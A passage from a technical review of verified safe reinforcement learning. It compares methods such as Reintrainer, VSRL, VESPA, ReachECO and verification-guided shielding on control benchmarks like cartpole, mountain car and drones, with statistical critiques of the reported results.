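Reintrainer was the only method to satisfy every property. Ordinary training also satisfied the properties for the pendulum, B1 and B2, so the evidence that the penalties help comes from mountain car, cartpole and Tora.

Yang and colleagues attribute Trainify's failures to the fact that it splits boxes but does nothing to discourage unwanted actions. This is plausible for mountain car and cartpole, where the new properties forbid particular actions. The Tora result is harder to explain, because in 2022 Jin and colleagues reported that Trainify had proved the same limits on the cart and arm for a set number of timesteps, using networks of the same sizes. The two studies may have used different horizons, and their verifiers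 work differently, so the new result does not necessarily mean the earlier proof was wrong.

Yang and colleagues also say that Reintrainer earns significantly more reward than both Trainify and the baseline in all cases, but all the methods tied on cartpole and Tora. Reintrainer's leads over the baseline of 1.9 points on mountain car (standard error 1.2), 10 on the pendulum (standard error 12) and 0.08 on B2 (standard error 0.13) could easily be due to chance. Its lead of 2.9 points on B1 is too large for that, but it compares only one trained network with another, so a second training run might give a different result. Reintrainer's advantage over Trainify is much clearer on the pendulum, where Trainify's average was about 200 points lower.

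### The pendulum ablation

To find out which parts of the penalty matter, Yang and colleagues trained the pendulum agent with six versions of the reward. They trained 20 policies with each version and tested each policy in 100 episodes.

| Penalty for a violation | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | −146.53 ± 7.36 |
| Fixed at −2 | −153.65 ± 6.93 |
| Unscaled distance to the edge of the region | −152.88 ± 10.60 |
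| Scaled distance, all densities set to 1 | −148.61 ± 10.43 |
| Scaled distance, measured densities | −151.94 ± 9.71 |
| Scaled distance, measured densities and gap (full method) | −144.79 ± 9.58 |

The full method beat the baseline by 1.74 points. If the figures after the ± signs are standard deviations over the 20 runs, the standard error of this difference is

√((9.58² + 7.36²) / 20) ≈ 2.7

The difference is therefore about 0.6 standard errors, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 7. This supports the claim that the penalties cause no large loss of reward, but not the claim that they increase it.

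The table's caption calls the ± figures standard deviations, while the text calls them variances. If they were variances, the standard error would be 0.9 and the difference would still fall just short of the usual 5% significance threshold. But they are much more likely to be standard deviations, because individual pendulum episodes have a standard deviation of about 86, mostly from their random starting angles, so averages over 100 episodes should vary by about 8.6 even if every policy is identical.

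The fixed penalty did reduce reward, scoring 7 points below the baseline and 9 below the full method, and both differences are more than three standard errors. Yang and colleagues conclude that more precise penalties work progressively better, but adding the measured densities lowered the average by 3 points. They suggest this may be due to the short training time, but the drop is also within the noise. The fixed penalty was probably much larger than the others, since neither of the distances without measured densities can exceed about 0.6 on this task before further scaling. A smaller fixed penalty might have reduced reward less, although the unscaled distance was also small and scored hardly any better.

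The ablation compares only rewards, on a task where the baseline's final network satisfied the property without any penalty. It therefore doesn't show whether the gap and the densities help a network pass a proof that it would otherwise fail. Mountain car or cartpole would have been a better test, because networks from ordinary training failed the proof on both.

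## Lengthening the proved horizon step by step (VSRL)

Reintrainer turns a failed proof into a penalty on the agent's reward, so the agent still has to discover by trial and error which changes to its network let the proof succeed. VSRL, the method in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024), instead computes bounds on where the policy can take the system and directly adjusts the network's weights to move those bounds away from unsafe states. It starts with a proof that covers one timestep and then lengthens the horizon.

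VSRL needs a neural network model of the environment, F, that predicts the next state from the current state and action. With policy π, the next state is F(s, π(s)). Joining k copies of π and F gives one long network that maps a starting state to the state k timesteps later. Unlike REVEL, VSRL verifies the network itself in every round of training. It doesn't block any actions, so its guarantee covers only the finished controllers.

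### How a bound becomes a training loss

VSRL uses the verifier α,β-CROWN, which replaces each bend or curve in a network with a pair of straight lines, one below it and one above. Most of the bends come from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For an input x between a negative number ℓ and a positive number u, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the lines as

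α·x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u·(x − ℓ) / (u − ℓ)

where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

Suppose a system has one state variable, s, which lies between −1 and 2, and the policy and model together give

next s = s − w·ReLU(s)

where w is a weight in the policy, currently 0.5. Simple interval arithmetic puts the ReLU's output between 0 and 2, and therefore the next state between −2 and 2. This is too pessimistic, because the upper limit combines s = 2 with a ReLU output of 0, which can't happen. The straight lines keep the connection between the two. With α = 1, the next state is at most s − 0.5·s, which never exceeds 1. The upper line shows that it is at least s − 0.5·(2/3)·(s + 1), which never falls below −1. In this case the range from −1 to 1 is exact.

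Now suppose the next state must not exceed 0.8. The upper bound is 2·(1 − w), so the loss can be

max(0, 2·(1 − w) − 0.8)

At w = 0.5 the loss is 0.2 and its slope is −2, so gradient descent increases w. At w = 0.6 the loss reaches zero, which proves the property for every starting state. The interval bound stays at 2 for any positive w, so its slope is zero and gradient descent could not use it to adjust w.

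This approach is called certified training. Training on counterexamples corrects the network at individual states, while certified training improves a bound over a whole region, which is what the verifier will have to check at the end. For an obstacle between positions a and b, VSRL's loss is

max(upper bound − a, 0) × max(b − lower bound, 0)

which is zero if the range of possible positions misses the obstacle on either side.

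### A curriculum of longer horizons

Bounds loosen as the chain of networks grows. Fifty timesteps ahead, they would probably overlap every obstacle if nothing had prepared the policy for the proof. VSRL therefore begins with a policy from an ordinary constrained method, divides the starting region into a grid and works through the horizon in phases. In phase k, it computes bounds on the state at timestep k for each grid cell. If any of them overlap an unsafe region, it trains the policy on

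reinforcement learning loss + λ × bound loss

until every cell passes or the phase reaches its maximum number of rounds. The algorithm adjusts λ to keep the two losses in proportion.

A change that makes timestep 30 safe could make timestep 12 unsafe again. To guard against this, VSRL stores the cells whose bounds came close to an unsafe region at the end of each phase and keeps them in the loss from then on. Some cells may still lack a proof when the curriculum ends, because VSRL moves to the next phase even if the current one runs out of rounds before every cell is proved.

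### Why reusing bounds saves nothing at five steps

The verifier needs the range of a ReLU's input before it can draw the lines for that ReLU. According to Li and colleagues' tutorial, the tightest simple method is to trace the bounds back through all the earlier layers to the start. The verifier then has to trace back through one step for the first copy of the policy and model, two steps for the second, and so on. A chain of k steps needs 1 + 2 + … + k single-step traces, so the work grows roughly with the square of the horizon.

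Incremental verification divides the horizon into segments. The verifier computes a box around the states at the end of one segment and starts the next segment from that box, so it doesn't trace back into earlier segments. The table compares the number of traces, assuming five-step segments, with the times Wu and colleagues measured for 20 epochs of lane following on a single grid cell.

| Horizon | Traces, whole chain | Traces, five-step segments | Time, whole chain | Time, incremental |
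|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 15 | 15 | 9.6 s | 9.4 s |
| 10 steps | 55 | 30 | 38.1 s | 9.4 s |
| 15 steps | 120 | 45 | 105.9 s | 17.4 s |
| 20 steps | 210 | 60 | 185.5 s | 24.8 s |

A five-step horizon is a single segment, so there are no earlier bounds to reuse and both methods do the same work. At 20 steps, the measured time falls by a factor of 7.5, more than expected from the number of traces, probably because the incremental method computes gradients only through the last segment. This also saves memory, since the calculation for a long chain can need more memory than a typical graphics processor has.

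Each new box loosens the bounds because it discards the relationships between variables. In the earlier B1 example, drawing a new box at every step gave a final width of 6.1. Drawing one every five steps would give 0.5, and drawing one only at the end would give 0.12. Longer segments therefore produce tighter bounds but take more time and memory.

### Several controllers for different starts

A single policy may not be provably safe from every starting state. VSRL keeps the policy for the cells of starting states where the full proof succeeds and groups the other cells by type of violation, such as which obstacle the drone might hit. It then fine-tunes a copy of the policy for each group, verifies it, and repeats the process for any cells that still fail. When an episode begins, the agent looks up its starting state and uses the matching policy throughout.

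The drone tasks had the greatest need for more than one controller. A single controller covered 97.6% of the starting region for a drone flying in a vertical plane (the 2D quadrotor) with fixed obstacles, 96.9% with moving obstacles, and 74.7% for a drone flying in three dimensions. In the vertical plane, four controllers were enough to cover the whole region with fixed obstacles, and two were enough with moving obstacles. However, the loop may never finish, because no number of controllers will help if a collision is unavoidable from some starting state.

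### Results on five control problems

Wu and colleagues compared VSRL with five constrained methods: PPO-Lag, PPO-PID, CAP, MBPPO and RESPO. The proved horizon is the number of timesteps for which the verifier could prove safety from every starting state. The table gives the best baseline result in each column, so the horizon and the reward may come from different baselines.

| Problem | State variables | Proved horizon, VSRL | Proved horizon, best baseline | Reward, VSRL | Reward, best baseline |
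|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Car avoiding moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| 3D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 12 | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

A few difficult cells can make a baseline's proved horizon very short. In lane following, no baseline had a proved horizon above 8, yet the verifier could prove between 88.5% and 99.8% of the starting region safe for all 80 timesteps. Under VSRL it proved the whole region safe, but VSRL earned 44% less reward than the best baseline. VSRL's advantage in proved safety was much larger on the 2D quadrotor with moving obstacles, where the verifier proved none of the region safe for 50 timesteps under four baselines and 57.1% under the fifth.

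None of the baselines trains its network to be verifiable, so the comparison shows that ordinary constrained training rarely produces networks that are easy to verify. It doesn't show how VSRL compares with other verified training methods. Wu and colleagues also don't report total training time, timesteps or violations during training.

In tests after training, VSRL's controllers had no violations in 500-timestep episodes from ten million sampled starting states per problem. The safest baseline on each problem avoided violations for 88.3% to 99.9% of starting states, depending on the problem.

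### What a 50-step proof leaves open

On the 2D quadrotor, a timestep lasts 0.02 seconds, so the 50-step proof covers the first second of a ten-second episode. The 3D quadrotor's proof covers 0.3 seconds. A drone could be safe throughout that time and still end up moving too fast to avoid the next obstacle. Judging by the tests, this is unlikely from a random start but still possible.

A finite proof can sometimes cover all future timesteps. If every possible trajectory returns to the starting region within the horizon, the same proof applies again from there. But these drones have to fly to a goal outside their starting region, so this doesn't work for them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is weaker than an inductive invariant, but argue that the shorter horizon is more practical.

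The proof also applies to the neural model rather than the drone. The models have two layers of 6 to 16 units each, and VSRL treats their predictions as exact, whereas VELM adds a margin for error. Small errors can build up over a long horizon. If the model adds an error of 0.001 to the position at each timestep and the dynamics enlarge existing errors by 5% per timestep, the predicted position could be off by 0.21 after 50 timesteps, about twice the width of the moving obstacles (0.1).

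### Allowing for errors in the model

Wu and Vorobeychik have since worked on this problem with Ma, Kantaros and colleagues in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026). Their method, ReCORS, also uses reinforcement learning, and learns a neural model from experience while it trains the policy. It lengthens the horizon when the policy passes the check at the current horizon, or after a fixed number of epochs.

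To allow for model error, Ma and colleagues compare the model's predictions with 1,000 separate trajectories. A statistical technique called conformal prediction turns the errors into margins that should contain a new trajectory with 90% probability. They then take another 2,000 starting states and check whether the predicted trajectory stays safe even with these margins. If a share v of the N starts pass, the probability of staying safe is at least

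(v − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ)

where α is the 10% chance that the margins miss the trajectory and δ, set to 5%, allows for sampling error.

On cartpole, Ma and colleagues report a high-probability guarantee for at least 50 timesteps, while none of their five baselines had a useful guarantee beyond 20. However, with these settings the formula gives at most 83%, even if all 2,000 starts pass. The theorem also assumes that the margins are 90% reliable from each start, but standard conformal prediction ensures this only on average over starts.

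A long horizon can also be misleading if the reward is ignored. On the 2D and 3D quadrotors, two of the baselines had horizons about as long as ReCORS's, but they did so by keeping their drones almost still, and they earned almost no reward.

Shen and Chou use certified training on the dynamics model itself. They fit the model to recorded trajectories, so this part is supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. Their loss is the prediction error over several steps plus a penalty based on the reachable sets, and the horizon grows during training. This should make the model easier to verify, but if the penalty also makes the model less accurate, a proof about it is weaker evidence about the real system.

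### Stability proofs without a horizon

Other researchers avoid long chains by training the controller together with a Lyapunov function. This is a function V that acts like a measure of energy: it is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. Suppose that for every state in a region where V is below some limit, the next state stays within the area the verifier has checked and

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(state)

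for a constant κ between 0 and 1. As with a barrier certificate, this one-timestep check proves that the system never leaves the region. It also proves that the system always approaches the target.

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains both networks with certified bounds. It divides the state space into boxes and splits the ones that fail. Unlike Trainify's splits, these affect only the proof and the training data, because the controller still receives the exact state. The verifier can start from the final boxes instead of dividing the space again, which cut verification time from 68 seconds to 2.7 on cartpole and from 144 seconds to 49 on the 2D quadrotor.

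Shi and colleagues' method shifts much of the computing time from verification to training. On the 2D quadrotor, a counterexample-guided method from 2024 took 8 minutes to train and 1.1 hours to verify, while theirs took 1.5 hours to train and 49 seconds to verify. Their total time was slightly longer, but the region they proved stable was 16 times as large. On a harder version, where the drone has to estimate its state from sensor readings, the total fell from 9 hours to 2.8. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* also trains on counterexamples, and its verification on the pendulum likewise took longer than training, at 26 minutes compared with 6 minutes of joint training.

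*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tests how reliably such methods succeed by running each one five times. The paper's own method first estimates the region from which the controller reaches the target, while expanding the training area, and then removes counterexamples.

| Method | Cartpole, successful runs | Cartpole, size of region | 2D quadrotor, successful runs | 2D quadrotor, size of region |
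|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample-guided, 2023 | 5 of 5 | 0.021 | not covered | not covered |
| Counterexample-guided, 2024 | not covered | not covered | 5 of 5 | 2.3 |
| Shi and colleagues | 1 of 5 | 0.93 | 4 of 5 | 45 |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | 5 of 5 | 306 | 5 of 5, without a full proof | 6.6 million |

The cartpole successes are formal proofs. On the 2D quadrotor, Li and colleagues searched for counterexamples to their own controllers' stability and found none, but could not complete the proof. They did prove, in 58 hours, that the drone never leaves a smaller region. Their cartpole proof took 21 hours, compared with 2.7 seconds for Shi and colleagues. This is partly because it covers a much larger region and continuous time instead of separate timesteps. The comparison predates the latest version of Shi and colleagues' paper, so the one success in five may understate what their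 method can do now.

One of Li and colleagues' experiments shows the risk of relying on test episodes. When they skipped the stage that removes counterexamples, every cartpole trajectory they sampled still reached the target, but all the controllers failed both the counterexample search and the formal check.

These stability methods start from known equations of motion and train the controller to reach and hold a target state, with no separate reward to maximise, so none of them is reinforcement learning. They suit a drone that has to hover, but VSRL's drones also had to fly around obstacles to a goal as quickly as possible, and a stability proof alone does not cover that.

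## Retraining a finished policy from the verifier's counterexamples (VESPA)

*VESPA* ("verifiable symbolic policy adaptation"; König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) starts with a finished policy that earns a high reward but fails verification. It finds the situations that lead to the failure, trains the policy further from those situations and verifies it again. VSRL instead uses the verifier's bounds to adjust the network's weights directly. With both methods, the guarantee covers only the final policy.

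### How a decision tree cuts up the state space

VESPA's policies are decision trees instead of neural networks. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about single variables, such as whether the pole's angle is above 0.02 radians. Each route through the questions ends at a leaf, which holds one action. The routes have at most seven questions, so each tree has at most 128 leaves. König and colleagues train the trees with the method from *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), which runs PPO directly on the tree. Older methods often trained a network first and then copied it into a tree, which could lose some of what the network had learned.

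Because each question in the tree tests only one variable, every leaf covers an axis-aligned box of states. Trainify also assigns one action to each box, but a tree learns its boundaries during training. The verifier can split a set of states exactly along these boundaries.

Suppose the starting box in cartpole has angles from −0.05 to 0.05, and the tree switches from pushing left to pushing right at 0.02. The verifier cuts the box at 0.02, moves one piece forward under a left push and the other under a right push, and repeats this for each new piece. If the tree cut every piece in two at each timestep, there would be more than a billion pieces after 30 timesteps. The verifier therefore drops duplicates and any piece that lies inside another with the same action, which loses no information. Unlike BBReach, the verifier never merges neighbouring pieces into a larger box, which keeps the proof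 tight but uses a lot of memory.

The pieces can be boxes or zonotopes. A zonotope is a symmetrical shape with flat sides, such as a parallelogram, which can tilt and stretch as the system moves. In B1 with the control off, a zonotope follows the turning square exactly, while upright boxes grow at every step. But zonotopes are harder to cut. If a leaf boundary slices a triangle off the corner of a tilted square, the verifier has to enclose the triangle in a larger shape, because a triangle is not a zonotope. König and colleagues use boxes for cartpole, where the policies switch actions often and there are many cuts. They use zonotopes for mountain car, where position and velocity strongly affect each other.

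### From a failure to a starting state

A fallen pole is no use as a starting state for retraining, because no action can save it. VESPA therefore records the actions that led to each failing piece. Starting from the part of the piece that breaks the property, it runs the equations of motion backwards through those actions to find the earlier states that led there.

On cartpole, VESPA goes back ten timesteps, or 0.2 seconds. König and colleagues chose this number by trying 2, 6, 10 and 14 on a separate group of policies. VESPA does not check whether the agent can still recover from the resulting region, so ten timesteps may sometimes be too few.

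The mountain car property is a liveness property with a deadline. The car must reach 0.45 within 200 timesteps from every starting position. The verifier detects a failure only at the deadline, but the mistake that caused it may have come at the start. VESPA therefore goes back all 200 timesteps, and its counterexamples are the starting positions from which the proof fails.

The policy then trains for another 100,000 timesteps with PPO. Half of the episodes begin in the counterexample regions, and each region is equally likely to be chosen, whatever its size. The other half begin in the usual starting states so that the policy doesn't get worse at handling them. An episode that begins partway through the horizon runs only for the remaining time. If a cartpole policy fails at timestep 64, for example, the extra episodes begin at timestep 54 and last up to 146 timesteps.

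Choosing starting states to speed up learning is an older idea. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) starts the agent near the goal, where success is easy, and gradually moves the starts further away. *BaRC* (2018) chooses the starts using reachability analysis, which computes the states that could lead to those the agent has already mastered. VESPA works backwards from failures instead of outwards from the goal. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) also trains on failures, adding to the training set scenarios in which a ship breaks its rules. It finds these scenarios by searching for violations instead of attempting a proof.

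VESPA needs a simulator that can start an episode in any state. On a real machine, someone would have to place the cart and pole thousands of times in positions from which recovery is almost impossible.

### Results on cartpole and mountain car

König and colleagues compared VESPA with an "uninformed" version that uses the same verifier and the same number of timesteps per round but starts every episode from the usual starting states. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of starting episodes from counterexamples.

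| | Cartpole | Mountain car, continuous actions |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per method | 48 | 60 |
| Timesteps of original training | 50 million | 1 million |
| Added timesteps, at most | 1.1 million (11 rounds) | 500,000 (5 rounds) |
| Median time per verification | 180 s | 23 s |
| Proved before | 63.8 of 200 timesteps | 55.7% of starting regions |
| Proved after, VESPA | at least 92.7 timesteps | 99.6% of starting regions |
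| Proved after, uninformed | at least 85.2 timesteps | 99.2% of starting regions |
| Full proofs, VESPA | 0 | 53 |
| Full proofs, uninformed | 0 | 46 |
| Average reward before | 496 | 84 |
| Average reward after, VESPA | 423 | 92 |
| Average reward after, uninformed | 477 | 92 |

On cartpole, VESPA's mean proved horizon reached 85.1 timesteps after two rounds, which added 200,000 training timesteps. The uninformed version needed ten rounds and a million added timesteps to get there. After three rounds, VESPA was ahead in 26 of the 48 pairs of runs and behind in 5. This is strong evidence that the counterexamples helped, although the 48 pairs come from only 12 distinct trees.

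The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of VESPA's 48 runs and 26 of the uninformed ones, which ended those runs early. Each counts only the timesteps proved by then, so the averages are lower bounds, and VESPA's true final lead could be larger or smaller than 7.5 timesteps. König and colleagues also left out 13 trees for which the verifier ran out of memory before finding any failure, so the starting average of 63.8 excludes them.

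VESPA's gain on cartpole came with a 15% fall in reward. König and colleagues suggest that reward fell because the extra training episodes stop at timestep 200, while reward is counted over up to 500 timesteps. The loop accepts any new policy whose proof is at least as long as the old one's, even if its reward is lower.

On mountain car, reward rose and most runs ended in a full proof. Earlier proofs for this task covered only 15% to 30% of the starting positions. But the evidence that the counterexamples helped is weaker here, because ordinary further training also did well. In 42 of the 60 pairs, both versions ended with a proof. In 11 pairs only VESPA did, and in 4 only the uninformed version did. Even if the pairs were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time, and they are not fully independent because they come from just six distinct trees.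 VESPA did use fewer timesteps, with 150 rounds over all its runs compared with 193 for the uninformed version.

König and colleagues give no training times. At the median verification time, verifying a cartpole policy 11 times would take 33 minutes on an H200 GPU.

### High reward and short proofs

König and colleagues found that reward in Cartpole was a poor guide to what the verifier could prove, even though it counts the timesteps survived and so seems to measure safety directly. They took six trees with average rewards of at least 490 out of 500 and tried to verify each for 200 timesteps. None passed, and for one the proof stopped after 27 timesteps.

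That proof may have stopped because of a false alarm, but simulation found real failures before timestep 200 for two of the six trees. For one of them, only 12 of 100 million sampled starts led to a failure, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a start. All six trees passed for the first ten timesteps, the horizon of a 2018 proof about cartpole trees.

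False alarms could also waste training on states the agent never reaches. On mountain car they were rare. König and colleagues simulated 1,024 episodes from each of 2,737 starting regions that had not been proved safe, and 98.6% of the regions contained a real failure. The cartpole evidence is less direct. Each step enlarged the boxes very little, but when they divided the starting states behind the first failure into 16 smaller boxes, the proof got past that point in 16 of 21 cases. They argue that false alarms can't have mattered much because the counterexamples clearly improved training. However, practice from a state can be useful even if the policy would never have reached it.

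### Finding whole regions of failures

Correcting a policy at a single counterexample may leave nearby failures untouched. Some tools try to enumerate every region where a network breaks a property. Marzari and colleagues suggest using these regions to guide further training, build shields or estimate the remaining risk. In their comparison, exact enumeration took 6,352 seconds on an aircraft collision-avoidance network, while an approximate method found 90.5% of the failing region in 0.3 seconds. On a cartpole network, approximate methods took 2 to 32 seconds to find about three quarters of the failing region.

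*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether such regions make better training data than random points. It trains certificates rather than policies. The policy is a fixed backup controller, and a neural network V learns which states the controller can keep safe. V must meet two conditions, much like a barrier certificate's: every state where V is zero or negative is safe, and the system never leaves those states. The method samples states, labels those that violate a condition, and fits a group of decision trees to the labels to find boxes where violations are likely. It then samples new points from these boxes and trains V on those that are violations. When it stops finding violations, an exact verifier checks the whole state space.

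On the pendulum, this took 1,563 ± 111 iterations, compared with 1,934 ± 506 when the counterexamples came from random sampling. With three runs each, the difference is about 1.2 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. The difference is much clearer on a robot arm with six state variables, where enumeration led to a verified certificate in 2,129 ± 81 iterations, while random sampling had not produced one after 5,000. This makes sense because random points rarely land in a small failing region when there are many variables.

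Enumeration was also faster than a search that follows gradients towards violations, taking 1,970 seconds on cartpole compared with 8,326. However, it certified a smaller share of the truly safe states, 45.0% compared with 45.9%. Clement and colleagues attribute this to upright boxes fitting cartpole's curved boundary badly. The study supports the view that well-chosen counterexamples are worth the effort of finding them. It does not test tracing failures back or starting episodes from them, because the training leaves the policy unchanged.

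### Repairing individual actions (ReachECO)

Retraining can change a policy's behaviour everywhere, including where it was already safe, and VESPA's loop is not guaranteed to reach a full proof. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) proposes correcting the policy together with a second network that predicts safety, but leaves experiments for later work. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining. Its method, ReachECO, changes only the actions that prevent the proof from succeeding.

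ReachECO works on policies that, like Trainify's, assign one action to each cell of a grid. When a set of reachable states touches an unsafe region, ReachECO searches for another action that would avoid the region. If it finds none, it goes back one timestep and searches for an action that allows a safe path for two timesteps, then three, and so on.

One of the benchmarks is adaptive cruise control. Suppose a car is 9.5 metres behind another and closing at 40 m/s. The benchmark allows an unrealistic deceleration of 100 m/s², so the car needs 40²/(2 × 100) = 8 metres to stop closing. If it coasts for one timestep of 0.1 seconds, it has only 5.5 metres left. Even with full braking from then on, it is 2 metres away after one more timestep and crashes during the next. ReachECO finds no safe action at 2 metres or at 5.5 metres. At 9.5 metres full braking prevents a crash, so ReachECO makes the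 change there. VESPA would always go back the same number of timesteps, even if that was not far enough.

Different repairs may need different actions in the same cell. ReachECO passes all the requirements to a constraint solver, which looks for one action per cell that satisfies them and stays close to the original policy. If the requirements conflict, ReachECO goes further back. Kresse and colleagues prove that the search always ends, either with a proved policy or with the answer "unknown". They also prove that it finds a repair whenever one exists among the actions it tries, provided the verifier is precise enough to confirm the repair and the solver doesn't time out.

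On cruise control, ReachECO was compared with several kinds of retraining. Some methods were given the exact boundary beyond which a crash is unavoidable, while for others only the crash itself was labeled unsafe.

| Method | Given the boundary | Outcome | Time | States with a changed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | proved | 2 s | 8.2% |
| ReachECO, full braking as the only new action | no | proved | 19 s | 12.6% |
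| Retraining on failures, same type of policy | yes | proved | 25 s | 96.9% |
| Retraining on failures, ordinary network | yes | proved | 1,760 s | 47.8% |
| Further reinforcement learning with a safety reward | no | still unsafe in tests | 47 s | 41.4% |

The further reinforcement learning took 200,000 timesteps, while ReachECO used none because it works entirely on the model. Its proofs for this task cover all future timesteps. The repairs also raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861, probably because the original policies crashed in 12% to 33% of test episodes and each crash reduced the reward by 2,000. The retraining methods in this comparison copied the correct action at each failure, and none started episodes from traced-back regions, so the results don't show how VESPA would have performed.

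In a task where a car steers around obstacles, the original policy had no violations in 1,000 simulated episodes, but its proof failed at the third timestep. ReachECO fixed this in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. Simulated cars almost never visited some of those cells, so some of the changes may have been responses to false alarms.

The search becomes slow when a mistake comes long before the crash. On an easier version of cruise control, with starting distances of up to 30 metres, ReachECO took 163 seconds without a record of the regions already lost and 29 seconds with one. With distances of up to 100 metres, it had to search at least 11 timesteps ahead. Trying a range of actions then became impractical unless ReachECO had the exact boundary, so the second row of the table allows only full braking. All three benchmarks have four state variables or fewer, and the method needs a policy with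 a fixed action in each cell.

### Shielding only where the proof fails

Kresse and colleagues compare a repaired policy to a shield built in advance that acts in only a few places. A designer can instead leave the policy unchanged and switch on an ordinary shield wherever the proof fails. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) do this in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* to reduce the shield's computing time.

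The method first uses fast sampling to divide the possible inputs into regions that look safe and regions that don't. An exact verifier then checks every region that looks safe and reclassifies any that fail. Finally, the method groups the unsafe regions into larger ones, because checking the current state against about 60,000 small regions would be slow. The larger regions include some safe states, so the shield may switch on unnecessarily, but it never stays off where it might be needed.

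Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 agents with PPO on a simple navigation task and examined the best five. None of the five collided in 100 test episodes, but all failed verification. Episodes took 31 to 40 times as long to compute with a shield running at every timestep, although it changed only 5% to 11% of the actions, and 13 to 22 times as long with the shield on only in the unsafe regions. The preparation took about two hours per agent on a computing cluster, nearly all of it for the exact verification. On a second task, a robot navigating without a map, episodes took 4.4 to 4.8 times as long with the shield always on and 1.5 to 3.6 times as long with it on only in the unsafe regions. Corsi and colleagues skipped the exact verification for this task, so those agents have only a probabilistic guarantee.

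*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) extends the idea to robots that follow instructions in everyday language using models far too large to verify. The large model passes a short list of numbers to a small network with two layers of 32 units. The small network also receives readings from safety sensors, such as the distances to nearby obstacles, and chooses the robot's action. The verifier checks only the small network, but checks it for every list of numbers the large model could produce.

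This certified between 79% and 99% of the small network's possible inputs, depending on the task. With a shield covering the rest, the robots had no violations in simulation, and the shield replaced at most 1.13% of actions. But the success rate of one policy fell from 80.1% to 68.2%, which suggests that replacing a few actions can reduce success considerably. On a real robot, 27.8% of episodes without the shield ended in a collision, compared with none of the 18 episodes with it. The success rate was 61.1% in both cases. Eighteen episodes without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 15%. The guarantee is also probabilistic. In the simulated tasks, up to 0.5% of the certified inputs could be unsafe, and a robot might encounter those inputs more often than their share suggests.

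## Training time, timesteps and violations compared across the benchmarks

Most of the experiments described so far leave out at least one of training time, timesteps and violations. In 2024, Yang and colleagues recorded all three for Reintrainer, Trainify and an unverified baseline. They ran all six benchmarks on the same workstation, so their figures are much easier to compare than results from separate papers. However, they report one number for each measure, with no spread across runs.

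### Training time

The table gives total training times in seconds. Reintrainer's times include verification and the measurement of gaps and densities.

| Benchmark | Reintrainer | Trainify, original settings | Trainify, baseline's settings | Baseline | Reintrainer ÷ baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 878 | 443 | 912 | 197 | 4.5 |
| Cartpole | 192 | 153 | 144 | 60 | 3.2 |
| Pendulum | 809 | 5,923 | 6,209 | 150 | 5.4 |
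| B1 | 84 | 304 | not run | 80 | 1.1 |
| B2 | 140 | 25 | not run | 54 | 2.6 |
| Tora, 3 layers of 100 | 491 | 716 | not run | 33 | 14.9 |
| Tora, 3 layers of 200 | 751 | 797 | not run | 48 | 15.6 |

Reintrainer took longer than the baseline on every task. On B1 and Tora the two methods used the same number of timesteps, so nearly all of the difference must come from verifying and analysing the network. That work took about 4 seconds on B1, 458 on the smaller Tora network and 703 on the larger one. Doubling the width of the Tora network added only 15 seconds to ordinary training but 245 seconds to verification and analysis. Trainify's total time rose by 11%, which fits Jin and colleagues' argument that network size hardly affects their verifier.

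Yang and colleagues consider the extra time worthwhile because it makes the policies more reliable. They expect to reduce it by running parts of the analysis in parallel or at lower precision. They also say that Trainify is only slightly faster than Reintrainer on three benchmarks, which is fair for cartpole. But with its original settings, Trainify took half as long as Reintrainer on mountain car and less than a fifth as long on B2. On the pendulum, it took seven times as long as Reintrainer.

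Trainify's final networks failed the property on mountain car, cartpole and Tora. Trainify is supposed to keep training until its proof succeeds, so either these runs stopped early or Trainify's own check passed and Reinfier's did not. The paper does not say which. The times for these tasks therefore compare a Reintrainer run that ended in a proof with a Trainify run whose final network failed the property.

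The baseline's networks also passed verification on the pendulum, B1 and B2, so ordinary training followed by a single verification would have given the same guarantee as Reintrainer on those benchmarks. A designer can't know this in advance, but trying ordinary training first takes little time when a baseline run lasts between one and three minutes.

### When saved timesteps pay for verification

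Suppose a real timestep costs c seconds more than a simulated one. A run that took T seconds and N timesteps in the simulator would then take T + c·N seconds on a real machine. If Reintrainer needs more computing time than another method but fewer timesteps, it becomes the faster of the two once c exceeds

(extra seconds) / (timesteps saved)

On mountain car, Reintrainer took 435 seconds longer than Trainify but used 530,000 fewer timesteps, so the two break even at 0.8 milliseconds per timestep. It took 681 seconds longer than the baseline and saved only 20,000 timesteps, so that break-even point is 34 milliseconds per timestep. The table uses Trainify's original settings.

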